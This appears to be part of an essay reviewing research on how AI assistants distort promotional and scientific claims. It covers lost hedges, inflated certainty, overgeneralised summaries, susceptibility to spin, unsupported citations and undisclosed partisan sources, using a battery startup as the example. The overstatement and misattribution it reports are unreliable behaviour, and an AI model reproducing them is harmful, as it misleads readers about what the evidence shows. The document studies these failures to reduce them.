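It may be easier to stop the source from disappearing in the first place. *Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026) tested 60 claims written in two ways, with the source and certainty either in labelled fields or in a bracketed aside. A model then compressed each claim, along with several other notes, into 25 words or fewer. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept the qualification in 30% of cases with labelled fields and 14% with asides, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept it in 56% and 41%. Making the aside longer didn't help.

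An assistant's notes could therefore have separate fields for the claim (100,000 cycles), the source (Donut Lab) and the status (no test found). However, labelled fields gave Sonnet almost no advantage on the seven claims where sources disagreed, so when a company and a laboratory contradict each other, the notes may need a separate entry for each.

### From "may" to "is"

An AI assistant may name the source of a claim but still make the claim sound more certain. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models rewrite scientific findings and sentences from radiology reports, without asking them to change the meaning. GPT-5.4-mini then judged whether the original or the rewrite sounded more certain, taking into account words such as "may", "suggests" and "according to".

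When asked to rewrite a finding as newspaper copy, Gemini 3.5 Flash changed the finding's stated certainty in 70% of cases and raised it in 50%. Claude Opus 4.7 changed it in 56% and raised it in 32%. GPT-5.4 changed it in 46% but raised it in only 15%, so it understated findings more often than it overstated them. Understatement would also mislead a reader, for instance by saying that a laboratory's measurement "may suggest" a result.

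These judgements are subjective, and the people who checked a sample agreed only weakly with each other. GPT-5.4-mini still matched their average view better than a typical individual did.

Repeated rewriting made some of the changes worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of radiology sentences after one rewrite and 40% after five. For scientific findings, most of the change happened in the first rewrite. An assistant that paraphrases its own notes several times should therefore compare the final sentence with the original page rather than its latest draft.

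The claim may also become broader. VTT found that one cell stored 409 Wh/kg. Writing "Donut Lab's batteries store 409 Wh/kg" applies that result to every cell the company makes. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) checked 4,900 summaries by ten models for three changes of this kind: dropping the limits on whom or what a result covers, changing the past tense to the present, and turning a description into a recommendation.

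In one example, a trial found that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. This wording omits the doses, the placebo and the 26-week period, so a reader could easily think the trial had shown that the drug is safe in the long term.

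Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion by this measure. When given a simple request to summarize each abstract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet included a broad conclusion in 31 summaries, ChatGPT-4o in 65 and LLaMA 3.3 70B in 89. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared summaries of full articles written by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with summaries that medical experts had written for other doctors. The models' summaries had almost five times the odds of containing a broad conclusion.

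The measure is strict enough to count changing "surgery was associated with less cancer" to "surgery is associated with less cancer" as an overgeneralization, though many readers wouldn't notice a difference. The researchers also didn't judge whether the broader conclusions were justified. All ten models are old now, but Belem and colleagues' results suggest that the wider problem of overstatement persists.

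*Generics in science communication* (2026) offers a possible cause. It found that two leading models interpret unqualified statements, such as "the drug reduces pain", more broadly than scientists may intend. Some caution may also be missing from the sources themselves. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that hedging words in abstracts on machine learning and language processing fell by 22.8% after researchers began using language models, although the timing alone doesn't prove that the models caused this.

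Asking for accuracy in general terms can backfire. When Peters and Chin-Yee told models not to introduce inaccuracies, the odds of a broad conclusion roughly doubled. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception and improved slightly. Belem and colleagues had more success with specific instructions, including one to preserve the original's certainty. These cut the share of news rewrites with altered certainty from 64% to 42%, and the remaining changes raised and lowered certainty about equally often. The two studies measured different things, but both give developers reason to name the details an answer must keep, such as the number of cells and the test conditions. Peters and Chin-Yee also suggest making systems report results in the past tense.

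### Spin in the source

An assistant can also copy a source's wording too closely. In medicine, "spin" means reporting that makes a treatment look better than the results justify. According to *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (2026), manual checks have found spin in 47 to 71% of the abstracts of trials that failed to confirm their hypothesis, depending on the field.

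*Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 models on 30 such abstracts from cancer trials and on versions rewritten by earlier researchers to remove the spin. One trial compared how long two breast cancer treatments held back the disease. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which patients got worse, was 0.92 in favour of the new treatment, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.74 to 1.14. The original abstract concluded that the new treatment was "at least as effective" as the old one, while the rewritten version concluded that it was not more effective. The interval allows for a rate up to 14% higher with the new treatment, so the trial did not rule out that it was somewhat worse.

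On average, the models correctly said whether an abstract contained spin 67% of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 97% of the time. When they then rated from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, spin raised their ratings by an average of 3.4 points, compared with 0.7 for human experts who had rated the same abstracts in the earlier study. Even the models that were good at detecting spin responded to it more strongly than the experts. Models in the experiment with planted research documents also recognised misleading material and then used it.

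Part of the models' response was reasonable, because the rewritten abstracts sometimes added unfavourable results that the originals had left out. In the breast cancer example, the rewritten abstract included a second measure on which the treatments did not differ significantly. A careful reader should rate the treatment lower after seeing that. The experts saw the same additions and changed their ratings much less, but it isn't obvious that 0.7 points was the right amount.

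The spin also remained when the models rewrote the abstracts for a ten-year-old's reading level. Three models rated the treatments 2.5 to 4.3 points more beneficial when they read simplified versions of the spun abstracts. The test included no human readers, and the three models were susceptible to spin, so the results can't show how much the simplified versions would mislead a patient.

When a model looked for spin just before it rated the benefit, this cut the average effect of spin from 3.4 points to 1.1. The check helped less on a second set of 150 abstracts from other medical fields, where the original effect was also smaller. A company's white paper could be spun in the same way, with accurate figures in a table and a generous conclusion above it.

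### What a citation check measures

Citations might help readers spot such problems. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) audited the citations of nine product configurations in August 2025. These were the ordinary search modes of You.com, Bing Chat, Perplexity and GPT-5, and the longer research modes of You.com, Perplexity, GPT-5, Gemini and Copilot. Each answered 303 questions, 168 of them leading questions about public debates and 135 from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology.

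Software divided each answer into statements and recorded which sources each statement cited. GPT-5 then checked every statement against every listed source. The audit calculated eight scores from these records, including four that bear on promotional claims:

| Score | How the audit calculated it |
|---|---|
| One-sided | Share of answers to debate questions that lacked either supporting or opposing statements |
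| Overconfident | Share of answers to debate questions that were one-sided and written in the most confident tone |
| Unsupported | Share of relevant statements that none of the listed sources supported |
| Citation accuracy | Share of citations that led to a source supporting the statement |

For example, if an answer has six relevant statements and its sources support five, 17% are unsupported. If four of its seven citations lead to a page that supports the statement, its citation accuracy is 57%.

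| Product | One-sided | Overconfident | Unsupported | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 54.7% | 15.2% | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5 search | 69.7% | 16.4% | 58.9% | 31.4% |
| You.com deep research | 63.1% | 19.6% | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Gemini deep research | 80.1% | 11.2% | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 0.0% | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity deep research | 63.1% | 5.6% | 97.5% | 58.0% |

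The other three search modes had citation accuracies of 40 to 68%. Perplexity's search mode was one-sided on over 83% of debate questions and nearly always used very confident wording. Perplexity's deep research mode used much less confident wording, but that doesn't help a reader much if the sources don't support the statements.

The differences between products are large, but some of the figures are doubtful. The audit rated 58% of Perplexity's citations as accurate but found that its sources supported only 2.5% of its relevant statements. These figures are hard to reconcile unless most of the accurate citations were attached to statements the audit classed as irrelevant. The paper also gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 50.3% in one place and 40.3% in another. GPT-5 checked whether sources supported the statements, and its judgments agreed only moderately with human ones (a correlation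 of 0.62).

One-sidedness depended partly on the question. GPT-5's deep research mode argued for a ban on bottled water when asked why it should be banned, and against a ban when asked why it should not be. Someone who asks "why is this battery a breakthrough?" may likewise get an answer that argues it is one. For technology claims, though, including both sides isn't enough. An answer that quoted Donut Lab's praise and a rival's scorn would pass as balanced even if it mentioned no tests.

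Later reports suggest that unsupported statements remain common. Petrova's *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* (2026) reports an analysis in which one in nine claims in AI Overviews lacked support in the cited sources. Although this audit covered different products and questions from *DeepTRACE*, its result looks better than most of the *DeepTRACE* results. In EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists found a significant sourcing problem in 31% of 2,709 answers to news questions from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The rate was 72% for Gemini and below 25% for each of the others.

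One of Gemini's answers in that study attributed a claim about Elon Musk to a Wikipedia page without linking to it. The page credited "some media outlets" and cited a paywalled article, so the reader couldn't find out who had first made the claim. A citation to a technology magazine can similarly lead back to the company's press release.

An answer can also name its source without disclosing the source's interest. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) describes a NewsGuard audit of 168 answers from seven chatbots. Of these, 48.2% cited at least one partisan site designed to look like local news, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan. NewsGuard sells labels that identify these sites, so it benefits from the finding, but others can easily check the omission. Similarly, a reader who sees a citation to "Battery Insider" would need to know if a battery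 company owned it.

### What the answer leaves out

None of the four scores drops when an answer fails to mention that a claim is untested, because they measure only what the answer contains. To catch the omission, someone has to compare the answer with what the reader needed to know.

The opposite mistake is to treat missing information as a negative result. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), which accompanies the EBU and BBC study, gives two examples from Perplexity. Czech law neither permits nor forbids surrogacy, but Perplexity said it was banned. In another answer, Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's site about whether Musk had given a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not. An assistant would make the same mistake if it found no test of a battery and concluded that the battery doesn't last.

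### Two answers from the same sources

The following passage is invented, but it condenses what Donut Lab was claiming in early 2026:

> The Donut solid-state battery stores 400 Wh/kg and lasts 100,000 charge cycles. The first production vehicles with it will arrive in early 2026.

Suppose that an assistant read this in late September 2026, along with VTT's test reports and the press coverage. It could blend them:

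> Donut Lab's solid-state battery stores 409 Wh/kg, as the Finnish laboratory VTT has confirmed, and lasts 100,000 charge cycles. Production vehicles with the battery arrived in early 2026.

Or it could keep them apart:

> Donut Lab says its battery stores 400 Wh/kg and lasts 100,000 cycles. In September 2026 the Finnish laboratory VTT measured 409 Wh/kg in one cell. Donut Lab supplied the cell, commissioned the test and set the test plan. Another outside measurement, reported in June, was less than 300 Wh/kg, but it may have been of an earlier cell. This search found no test of the 100,000 cycles or of 400 Wh/kg in a production vehicle. Donut Lab announced production vehicles for early 2026, but none was on the road by September.

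The first answer contains one plainly false statement, that the vehicles "arrived", where the source has "will arrive". A fact-checker could catch that by comparing the sentence with its source. The misleading "and" in the first sentence is harder to catch. VTT measured the energy density but not the lifespan, and most readers would assume it had confirmed both because "and" joins them. The description "solid-state" is also only the company's claim.

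A buyer can see from the second answer that the energy density claim has some support and the lifespan claim has none, and an engineer can see which test to ask for next. The answer doesn't include a verdict on whether the battery is good or bad.

### Length and fairness to new companies

The second answer is more than three times as long as the first. If an assistant wrote this much about every claim, readers might stop reading, and GPT-5's deep research reports already averaged 142 statements. The added length could also make it less clear where each claim comes from. *CryptoAnalystBench* (2026) cites research in which systems usually cited the right source, but longer answers left more of their content without full attribution.

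Most statements, such as a price or a launch date, don't need a label, though. The label matters for the claim that would change the reader's decision, and it can be short:

> Donut Lab says its battery lasts 100,000 cycles, but this search found no test of that. VTT measured the advertised energy density in one cell that the company supplied.

This is one word longer than the blended answer. It leaves out the vehicles and the lower measurement, which the assistant could put further down. A long report could also state the status of a group of claims once instead of repeating "the company says" in every sentence.

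The objection about fairness is harder to answer because few new companies have an independent test to show, and some readers will take "no independent test" to mean "probably doesn't work". None of these studies measured how readers interpret the phrase. An assistant can reduce the risk by adding how long the product has been available and whether outsiders could have tested it. It can also write "says" instead of "claims", since many readers hear "claims" as an accusation.

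Leaving out the label that marks a claim as promotional would be unfair to a company that paid for a proper test and let the laboratory publish whatever it found, because its claim would look no better supported than a competitor's slogan.

The label should also apply to claims by established companies. Models tend to favour familiar names, so an assistant might mark a start-up's claim as untested but repeat a famous manufacturer's as fact. In 2020, an assistant that warned hospitals about a start-up's untested sepsis model should have given the same warning about Epic's.
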